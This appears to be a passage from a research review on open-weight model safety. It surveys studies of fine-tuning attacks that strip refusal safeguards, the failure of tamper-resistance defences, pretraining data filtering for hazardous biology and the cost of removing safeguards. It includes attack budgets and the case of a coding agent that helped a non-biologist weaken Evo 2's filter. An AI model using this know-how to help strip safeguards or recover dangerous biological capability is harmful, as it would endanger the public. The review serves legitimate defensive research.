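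Some of the nine attacks imitate a user who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards while training it on harmless data. The others are deliberate and include several forms of harmful fine-tuning and one method that alters the model's internal representations as it runs. For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran an automated search over 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result. They discarded any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is.

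No model withstood all nine attacks. The worst result for every model was above 0.74, and for undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters it was between 0.86 and 0.90. TAR did best of the five defended models. Its worst result was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88, but before any tampering it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from not answering in the requested format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

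CRL, a defence that builds on rerouting, preserved the model's ability and helped a little against accidental weakening of its safeguards. After harmless fine-tuning, average harmfulness was 0.26 with CRL and 0.35 without it. CRL made no difference against deliberate tampering, after which the average was 0.85 in both cases.

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences into three models themselves, using the default settings from each defence's original paper. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness after deliberate tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two chat models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine were worse than useless on the Llama models, where they cut MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1 while harmfulness after tampering stayed at 0.70 or more. (A model that has lost that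 much ability probably gives poor help with anything dangerous, but nobody would want it for legitimate work either.)

The defences did better against a weaker attack, which lasted at most 64 steps and used training data that was only 2% harmful. With settings chosen for this attack, Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. Such a defence might help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company can limit how long customers train and first remove most of the harmful examples from their data, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't do either. When Hossain and colleagues returned to full-strength fine-tuning, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of the defences they had tuned.

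Larger models were no harder to tamper with. Under one form of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for Llama-3-8B, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. These preliminary tests covered two larger models, both much smaller than the leading open-weight models of 2026, but they give no reason to expect that size alone will solve the problem.

Hossain and colleagues named a method called Triplet as a leading defence in their February summary. Their revised paper, published for a conference in August, drops that claim and reports that current defences largely fail. The paper covers only defences meant to preserve refusals. It does not test models whose developers had filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

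### A score for the whole course of an attack

TamperBench records the worst state an attacker can reach, but not how long it takes to get there. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, check the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each check they multiply two numbers:

score(*t*) = safety(*t*) × capability(*t*)

Here *t* is the number of steps so far. Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Because the two are multiplied, the score is low if either is low. The final result, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the curve of these scores. The published values are all below 1, so they appear to be this area divided by the number of steps, which gives the average score over the attack.

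Suppose three models go through the same attack, with the invented scores below. Model A resists for 400 steps and then fails. Model B fails within 100 steps. Model C's own defence damages it so badly that it gets nearly everything wrong from the start.

| Steps | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safety × capability | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.6 |
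| A: score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| B: safety × capability | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.3 × 0.6 |
| B: score | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| C: safety × capability | 0.9 × 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.15 |
| C: score | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

The average is the mean of five midpoints, each halfway between the scores at the start and end of a 100-step interval. A's average is (0.42 + 0.42 + 0.42 + 0.42 + 0.30) ÷ 5 = 0.396, B's is (0.30 + 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.18) ÷ 5 = 0.204, and C's is 0.135. A and B have the same scores before and after the attack, so a test that measured only those scores would miss the difference between them.

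Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models. TAR came last with 0.145, for the same reason as model C. Its average safety was 0.917, higher than the 0.75 a model would get by guessing at four-option questions, presumably because it often failed to give a valid answer at all. Its average capability was 0.144. An undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316, a Llama 3 model with rerouting 0.297 and one with latent adversarial training 0.321. (Latent adversarial training means disturbing a model's internal representations during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway.)

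The lead of 0.005 for latent adversarial training is too small to mean much, because changing the number of examples per step moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, and each test had only 100 questions. Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, which has no special defence against tampering, had the highest score, 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully made training data may explain this, but they did not test the idea.

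The score also counts self-destruction as a failure. If an attack ruins a SEAM model's general ability, the score falls too, even though the defence has worked as its developers intended. TamperBench would discard the same attack as unsuccessful. Developers comparing a self-destructing model with other defences should therefore report safety and capability separately alongside the score.

### Why the protection wears off

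Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, offer a general explanation for these failures. They examined 15 defences against harmful fine-tuning, 12 of them published since 2025, and found that each protects only against a limited kind of attacker. The developer must choose a defence before releasing the weights. The attacker can then decide how long to train, and the defence cannot adapt.

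Each of the four kinds of defence has its own limit. Some make refusals stable against small changes to the weights or internal representations, but an attacker who trains for enough steps can make a large change. Others scramble the model's existing representations of harmful material, but further training can build new ones. TAR and similar methods train the model against short simulated attacks of, for example, 64 steps, and nothing in their design ensures that they hold against much longer ones. SEAM and similar methods make the gradients for harmful and benign tasks oppose each other, so that learning harmful tasks damages the model's general abilities. The developer can enforce this opposition only until release, and it may disappear as the attacker's training changes the weights.

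To test this, Zloczower and colleagues built each of six defences into four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They attacked each combination at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. The attack was deliberately simple and unusual only in its length. They trained each model on 9,000 harmful examples, going through the set three times in 3,375 steps, and did not adapt the attack to the defence.

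All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1-8B at the fastest speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness began to rise during the first pass through the examples, at about the same point as in the undefended model, so many of the defences did not even delay the rise much.

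Some attacks also reduced the model's general ability. Qwen3-8B, protected by a defence called VAA, was moderately harmful after the attack, at 0.241, but its general score had fallen from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker gained little. On Llama-2 with the Vaccine defence, however, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and general ability improved.

Only one combination of defense and model held, which was VAA on the model Zephyr. Its harmfulness score never exceeded 0.069 at any speed. But even before any attack, VAA had lowered Zephyr's measured general ability by more than a third, from a score of 0.664 to 0.425. VAA did not hold on the other three models, and Zloczower and colleagues cannot say whether it would have held against a longer attack on Zephyr.

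The experiment left out TAR, SEAM and all the methods that scramble harmful representations, and it tested each combination only once. The argument about SEAM's gradients is therefore a prediction, since Wang and colleagues' main attacks lasted only 250 steps. Testing SEAM over several thousand steps could show whether self-destruction lasts longer than the other approaches.

Developers of closed models also face attackers who adapt, but they can respond, as Anthropic did after Fable's suspension. The developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate, before release, every attack that anyone will try for as long as copies exist. That is much easier when the developer has filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data, because an attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of uncovering what it already knows.

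## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A model may fail to answer a question about virology because it has learned to refuse, or because it never learned any virology. The two can look alike to a user, but if the model is refusing, a little fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. If it never learned the subject, someone has to collect texts on virology and train the model enough for it to learn from them. The main argument for data filtering is that it makes this extra work necessary.

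Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text can show whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or the knowledge is only suppressed. Encyclopedia articles on other subjects can't teach a model virology, so if its virology scores rise after training on them, it already had the knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models trained on filtered data and to models defended by circuit breaking, the rerouting method that scrambles a model's handling of harmful material. The circuit-broken models soon regained their knowledge of hazardous biology, but the models trained on filtered data did not.

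### How the Deep Ignorance filter worked

*Deep Ignorance* is a paper by the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team wanted to compare models that differed only in whether their training data covered subjects such as dual-use virology, bioweapons and the genetic engineering of viruses. Their tests cover facts that are harmless in themselves but close to what a weapon-maker would need.

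The filter has two stages. For the first, the researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. A simple program then searched every training document for the terms and kept those containing fewer than two, about 92% of the total. In the second stage, a small classifier checked the rest and kept those that were only general biology. Few documents reached the classifier, so it used 0.83% as much computing as training the model did.

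O'Brien and colleagues trained models with two versions of the filter. The strong version skipped the classifier and threw out everything the keyword search had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a short final stage, which used more specialised text. The weak version did the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Both versions err towards removing too much, because a missed document can teach the model something dangerous.

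All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. To reach that total, the filtered models were trained again on a little of the remaining text. The researchers compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model and with unfiltered models that had circuit breaking, alone or combined with latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because they considered it too computationally demanding and delicate.

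It was difficult to measure how little a model knew, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, against 25% for guessing. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second test, which measured the probability the model assigned to each option without showing it the options together.

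### What the filtered models withstood

The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second test. On the multiple-choice test, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the models were not strong. The team stopped training once the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original biology test, and standard benchmarks may not show what a leading model would lose if developers removed a twelfth of its training documents.

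The main attack trained each model on the 24,453 documents that had supplied the keywords, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. By the researchers' measure, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the models with defences added afterwards. TAR's developers claim that it resists hundreds of steps.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate from the reported running times that one such attack takes close to ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. They also read the result less favourably than O'Brien and colleagues do, taking 10,000 steps as roughly what an attacker needs to recover the lost knowledge.

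O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They expect the training texts to be the main obstacle. The documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and the researchers suggest that an attacker might need considerable expert effort and have to spend tens of thousands of dollars to build a good collection. Nobody has measured how good the collection has to be. If a rough one scraped from public journals works nearly as well, most of this protection disappears.

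As well as withholding knowledge, the team tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude rewrite the biology documents with errors and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn real biology under attack, but it often raised their scores on the hazardous-biology tests. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology taught the models enough to exploit hints in the questions.

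### The filter that made no visible difference

OpenAI filtered the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, with a much less encouraging result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused its filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from GPT-4o and roughly halved several biology datasets.

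Wallace and colleagues tested whether the cut had worked by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model showed more capability in biology than in any other area.

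The most likely explanation is that OpenAI removed too little data. Important facts appear in many documents, so a model trained on half of them will still be exposed to most of the facts. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every document on the subjects they targeted.

The tests differed too. O'Brien and colleagues tested recall of specific facts about hazardous biology. OpenAI's tests included finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment had failed. Those tasks depend heavily on ordinary biology that no sensible filter would remove.

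The comparison was also loose, because gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in more than their training data. Wallace and colleagues do not say whether o4-mini's data also went through the GPT-4o filters. If it did, the comparison tests only the halving. A model as large as gpt-oss, with about 120 billion parameters, may also be able to work out much of what is missing from its data. The comparison can't rule that out, but it gives no particular reason to believe it either.

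Wallace and colleagues suggest that if halving the biology data made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by adding biology data back, though this is reassuring only if the model isn't already dangerous.

### Whole fields, narrow topics and attitudes

Casper and colleagues observe that, in the published experiments, filtering seems to build durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does not seem to do so when it targets narrow scientific topics, or attitudes such as a readiness to insult people or go along with harmful requests.

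O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering fails to remove attitudes such as rudeness or compliance. Precise facts come from a small part of the training data, which a developer can remove, but attitudes don't depend on precise facts, and a model can learn them from almost any text. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model has to recognise toxic language to avoid it. When O'Brien and colleagues used fine-tuning to attack some of Maini and colleagues' filtered models, those models were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones.

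*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is an exception to this pattern. It used keywords to remove documents that discuss AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and reports that discussion of AI in the training data affects how well models behave. Filtering can apparently change a model's attitudes, but this doesn't show that the change would survive an attacker's fine-tuning.

Filtering out only a narrow topic probably fails because the model still knows the surrounding field. If a model knows virology well but has never read about one particular virus, an attacker can fill the gap with few documents. A developer who wants a lasting effect has to remove the surrounding field as well, which hurts legitimate users more.

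### Filtering word by word

Removing whole documents wastes useful text. An article about hydroponic farming may contain one sentence on food poisoning, and a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to judge each token instead. During training, the model either learned nothing from the flagged tokens or saw a blank placeholder in their place. Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

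The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered one. It would need about one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the largest model with placeholders in place of filtered tokens, and about one-thirtieth of that used for the largest model with document filtering. The models with filtered tokens scored close to chance on medical exam questions and slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology.

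The obstacle for an attacker is smaller than 7,000-fold, because ordinary web text contains only a little medicine and an attacker can train on medical text alone. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. O'Brien and colleagues found a far larger advantage for document filtering, possibly because they deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford set their classifier to balance the two kinds of error.

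A filtered model still needs to refuse sensibly, because a confident wrong answer about a pathogen isn't useful. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model with placeholders learned this better than the unfiltered one and refused about twice as many medical questions. The model with document filtering learned it badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the models learn to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text. This would also explain why their filtered models were poor at telling removed subjects apart, such as neurology and infectious disease.

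*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds active suppression to filtering. At intervals during pretraining, the method adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text, then resumes ordinary training. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. This is a large gain, but the model had one billion parameters, and attacks on filtered models of that size need so little training that 20 times as much may still be very little.

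### Viral proteins

Developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text, already rely on filtering. The makers of two prominent open-weight models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left many viral sequences out of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well this works by training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data.

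Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability. This cost $47 to $79 for the largest model in the most expensive case and, at the researchers' prices, about $15 for a model with 650 million parameters.

The proteins that matter most for safety were cheaper to recover than average. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovering those of the most worrying pathogens cost the equivalent of $4 to $6, and the model had caught up on influenza A by the first check. Viral sequences are also mostly public, which saves the attacker the work of assembling the data. O'Brien and colleagues count on that work as the main obstacle for text.

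Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may have to restrict access to the models or to the data. They found some support for restricting data. When they filtered only some viral families out of the training data, the models did worse mainly on those families and did not readily compensate by generalising from other viruses.

### Putting the knowledge where it can be cut out

With filtering, a developer must choose between a model with dangerous knowledge and one without it, or pay to train both. Several groups have tried to get both models from one training run by collecting that knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete.

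*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called GRAM, which adds a small module for each sensitive subject to the layers of an ordinary model. When the model trains on virology papers, for example, the virology module is switched on and learns from every batch, while the shared part of the model learns from only some. Ordinary text trains mainly the shared part. Deleting the virology module afterwards removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

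Researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming language. Deleting modules gave nearly the same results as training five separate models on filtered data, while using a fifth of the computing. A developer could publish the weights without the sensitive modules and offer the complete model to vetted customers through a hosted service.

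GRAM has a clear advantage over ordinary filtering when the labels are incomplete, as they always are in practice. Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, then measured how well each model predicted the forbidden text. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model given 85% of the normal training, so it had learned most of what it was meant to miss. The GRAM model did as well as an ordinary model given 60%. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which describes a related method, suggests that once some weights begin to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes the same weights, which the developer later sets to zero.

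There is less evidence on tampering. Roland and colleagues attacked their models with about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used. GRAM resisted this attack about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning, but the researchers expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They also don't know how later stages of training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would affect the separation.

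*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large open-weight models. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The method trains designated experts on hazardous material and trains the others to work without them, so that any hazardous knowledge already in the others decays. A developer could use it on a finished model without repeating the pretraining. But knowledge that has only decayed may come back quickly, as it does after unlearning.

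*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead keeps the knowledge in the model and trains it to give hazardous answers only after a special marker. The hosting software inserts the marker for authorised users, and others cannot type it. This could suit a closed service, but it would not protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can insert the marker.

### Biology is easier to separate than hacking

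Dangerous biology is a reasonable target for filtering because most users never need it. A model can write software, translate contracts and explain photosynthesis without being trained on papers about how influenza spreads between mammals. Vaccine researchers and virologists lose out because they need those papers. The developer of an open-weight model has to either leave the papers out of the training data or give the knowledge to everyone.

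Cybersecurity lacks such a boundary. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same detailed understanding of how programs work that makes a model good at writing them, so a filter that removed it would ruin the model as a programming tool. Defenders also need the offensive skill. Fasano and colleagues report that members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open problem for filtering for this reason, and Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to separate skills that overlap so much. Their own cybersecurity module does not show whether the skills can be separated, because they tested how well the model predicts research papers, not whether it can carry out attacks.

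A model can also get better at hacking after pretraining, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did. According to the company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its improvement, in both hacking and programming, came from further training. A filter on the pretraining data could not have prevented this improvement.

The model card calls the cyber ability "emergent" and reports that it developed faster than the company expected. But Z.ai had deliberately trained for it by adding data on discovering vulnerabilities to the training data (baeke.info, 2026).

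Z.ai could have left that material out, and GLM-5.3 would probably be worse at hacking. It is less clear whether this would protect against an attacker who is willing to train the model further. In biology, the attacker has to find texts that contain the missing facts, but in cybersecurity, a model can improve by practising on software, because software can automatically check whether an exploit works. The attacker then needs computing power and skill more than secret documents. This training is harder and more expensive than simple fine-tuning, so leaving the material out would stop amateurs for a while, but not a well-funded group.

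### Agents that can look things up

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues used the abstracts of biology papers to write 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to a model trained on filtered data helped, because the model then handled the subject badly even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also withstood some other attacks better than either defence alone. But none of the defended models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the relevant text alongside the questions.

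O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model may add little when a search tool can find the information, because a person could search for it without the model. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for an agent that can read hundreds of papers, compare them and explain the result to a novice. Earlier work had also shown that browsing substantially improves scores on biological risk, which is why Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web in their worst-case tests.

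But the abstract test may make filtering look weaker than it is, because the researchers gave each model exactly the right passage. An agent working on a real project has to find the relevant sources, notice which are wrong and fill in what nobody has written down, and a model with no background in the subject should be worse at all of these. Comparing filtered and unfiltered models on a long research task with web access would be a much better test of how much protection filtering gives now, but nobody has done it.

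If the agent does manage well, the attacker can skip fine-tuning and give the agent a folder of the documents that would have been the training data to search. A hosting company could control what its model can look up, but someone running a downloaded model can connect it to anything. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that closed developers give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use knowledge.

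### Does filtering still work in very large models?

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute give as their best guess that the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models are choosing the training data and auditing with full access to the model. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported looking into some kind of data filtering, but the institute notes that details of their methods and effectiveness are not public. The controlled experiments all use models far smaller than the leading ones.

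| Study | Largest model (parameters) | What the developers removed | Effect as models grow | Resistance to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Increases | Up to 13 times that of unlearning |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Increases | Undone for under $80 |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Three sciences and a programming language | Increases | Tested only against a small attack |
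| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology | One size only | Undone for under $100, plus the cost of data |
| Wallace and colleagues | About 120 billion | Some biology | One size only | No effect to undo |

In all three studies that compared models of different sizes, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest this is because small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models learn more about specific subjects, which they can't do if the relevant text has been filtered out.

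It is less clear whether filtering also becomes harder to undo as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less medical text to recover, as a share of their pretraining text. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share increased with model size. The results may be compatible, because Rathi and Radford pretrained their larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same amount.

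Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that a capable model could infer dangerous knowledge from harmless data, since language models have been surprisingly able to piece together facts that no single document states. The widening gap is evidence against this, at least for models of up to five billion parameters. The protein experiments provide more mixed evidence. After further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. The unfiltered model improved with the same training and stayed ahead, but the filtered one had regained much of the missing ability from data that the filter allowed.

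Filtered models can also become more dangerous even as they fall further behind unfiltered ones. As the protein models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved at predicting viral mutations, though only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones. The risk of misuse depends on how much a model can help, not on how far it trails a model that nobody released. A very large filtered model could therefore contain more hazardous biological knowledge than a small unfiltered one. Developers can find out only by testing the model itself, including after further training meant to restore the missing knowledge.

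## How long the cost of removing a safeguard can deter misuse

Enough further training has undone almost every safeguard that researchers have tested on open-weight models. A safeguard could still prevent misuse if undoing it cost more than most attackers can afford. The estimate that $200 is enough to undo the best safeguards comes from a 2026 essay on open-weight safeguards and biological risk. The essay argues that no price barrier lasts long because computing keeps getting cheaper.

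### The falling ceiling

The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody will pay more to remove a model's safeguards than it would cost to train a comparable model without them. The cost of training from scratch is therefore a ceiling on how expensive removal can usefully be.
2. The ceiling falls every year, because chips get cheaper and researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing.
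3. Even a perfect safeguard, which costs as much to remove as the model cost to train, therefore only buys time.
4. Current safeguards are nowhere near perfect, so they buy much less.

The maximum cost of removing a safeguard may be lower than the full cost of training a model. Most pretraining data is irrelevant to any particular misuse, so an attacker who wants one dangerous capability can skip most of it.

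The essay takes its rates from Epoch AI. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, and the computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Together, these make training a model to that level 4.2 times cheaper each year. The essay treats 1.4 as a cautious minimum for the yearly fall in cost and 4.2 as a central but uncertain estimate, since training methods tend to improve in jumps.

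Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences, cost roughly $10 million to train by the essay's estimate. Imagine a safeguard for it that also costs $10 million to remove. The number of years before an attacker can afford this is

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r)

Here *C* is the cost today, *B* is the attacker's budget, *r* is the factor by which costs fall each year and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Attacker's budget | Costs fall 1.4 times a year | Costs fall 4.2 times a year |
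|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 13.7 years | 3.2 years |
| $10,000 | 20.5 years | 4.8 years |

For the faster rate, the essay gives about four and six years, but its own assumptions imply 3.2 and 4.8, so the cost would deter misuse for slightly less time than it concludes. The choice of rate matters far more than this error. If only hardware improves, a perfect safeguard on Evo 2 would hold off an attacker with $10,000 for two decades.

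By the same formula, a safeguard that costs twice as much to remove would deter misuse for just under six months longer at the faster rate and about two years longer at the slower rate. If it costs ten times as much to remove, the gain is 1.6 years at the faster rate and nearly seven years at the slower rate.

### What three years of protection would take

Suppose the aim is to keep removal above $10,000 for three years while other defences are put up. The cost today has to be $10,000 multiplied by three years of decline:

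$10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000

$10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $740,000

The $200 estimate is too low by a factor of about 140 in one case and 3,700 in the other.

The $10,000 threshold is a judgment call. If it were $30,000, Clymer and colleagues' limit for a lone novice, the two requirements would rise to $82,000 and $2.2 million. According to the essay, $10,000 probably would not stop the people who matter most, because anyone who can pay to make a pathogen in a laboratory and turn it into a weapon already faces larger expenses.

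The $740,000 figure is probably too pessimistic for a model that already exists. Much of the threefold yearly gain comes from better ways of training new models, which an attacker cannot apply to a model whose design and pretraining are fixed. The attacker still benefits from cheaper chips and better fine-tuning methods. Better training also lets developers put the same ability into smaller models, whose safeguards are cheaper to remove, so an attacker can get some of the remaining savings by switching to one of those.

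For small models, the ceiling set by the cost of training from scratch can be too low. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered model behind the $200 estimate on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as they used to attack it. If a token costs the same in both cases, training that model from scratch would cost about $360,000, less than half of the $740,000 requirement. So if costs really fall by a factor of 4.2 each year, no safeguard could protect a model of this size for three years from an attacker with $10,000.

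Larger models might do better. The essay assumes that removal cost follows a power law:

C = C₀ · (N ÷ N₀)ᵏ

- *C* is the cost of removing the safeguard from a model with *N* parameters.
- *C₀* is the known cost for a model with *N₀* parameters, here $200 at 7 billion.
- *k* sets how quickly the cost grows with size. If *k* is 0, size makes no difference. If *k* is 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to strip, and if *k* is 2, a hundred times as much.

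A model with 70 billion parameters is ten times the starting size, so 200 × 10ᵏ must reach 27,000, which gives a *k* of about 2.1. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes and starting costs.

| Removal cost at 7 billion parameters | *k* needed at 70 billion: slower / faster decline | *k* needed at 700 billion: slower / faster decline |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.7 / 4.2 | 1.4 / 2.1 |
| $200 | 2.1 / 3.6 | 1.1 / 1.8 |
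| $1,000 | 1.4 / 2.9 | 0.7 / 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 / 1.9 | 0.2 / 0.9 |

With the essay's starting cost, every value of *k* in the table is above 1, so removal cost would have to grow faster than the model does unless developers started with a safeguard five to fifty times as strong.

### Whether $200 is the right starting point

Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of the same attack at about $50, which would raise every requirement in the table. Attacks on other filtered models have cost less. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 regained a filtered capability after less than an hour of fine-tuning on one high-end chip. That much computing costs a few dollars. The capability concerned viruses closely related to the training examples, so the result may be weak evidence about harder cases.

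By contrast, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black spent about $760 fine-tuning the same model, including fees for the AI agent that did most of the work. The two tests of the model's filter therefore differ in cost by a factor of 100 or more, mainly because the testers had different aims and stopped at different points.

All these figures are for fine-tuning alone. Since *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found cheaper routes, they may overstate the removal cost.

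However, the estimates leave out the cost of finding suitable training texts, which for some subjects could be much higher than the cost of computing.

### Computing, data and skill

If an attacker's main expense is data, cheaper chips hardly help. Righetti and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They estimate that it cost around $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. But it was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to build.

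A twentyfold fall over five years is about 1.8-fold a year, faster than the essay's 1.4-fold. If that rate were typical, removing a safeguard would have to cost about $60,000 today to deter for three years an attacker who can spend $10,000. But this is one rough estimate for one model, and "as little as" suggests the low end of a range.

The $12 billion shows that a ceiling based on computing can be misleading. If nobody had published the data, an attacker with unlimited chips could not have trained AlphaFold 2. Because the data are public, the ceiling is low, and labour adds little to it. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model that matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 2's successor, in four months. The falling-ceiling argument is therefore strongest where the relevant data are already public, as most viral sequences are, and weaker for knowledge held only in private datasets or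 by experienced researchers.

Suppose computing costs $200 and good training texts cost $20,000, which is in the range O'Brien and colleagues expect. Removing the safeguard would then exceed a $10,000 budget until the texts became much cheaper, however far the price of chips fell. But the first attacker to assemble a collection of texts can share it, and AI agents are making such collections easier to assemble.

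Righetti and colleagues tested how far agents also reduce the skill required. Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to repeat an experiment in which Black and others had weakened Evo 2's data filter. In one weekend, the agent gathered the data from public sources, adapted the software and ran the training. Lukosiute got no refusals from Claude and no questions about the purpose of the work.

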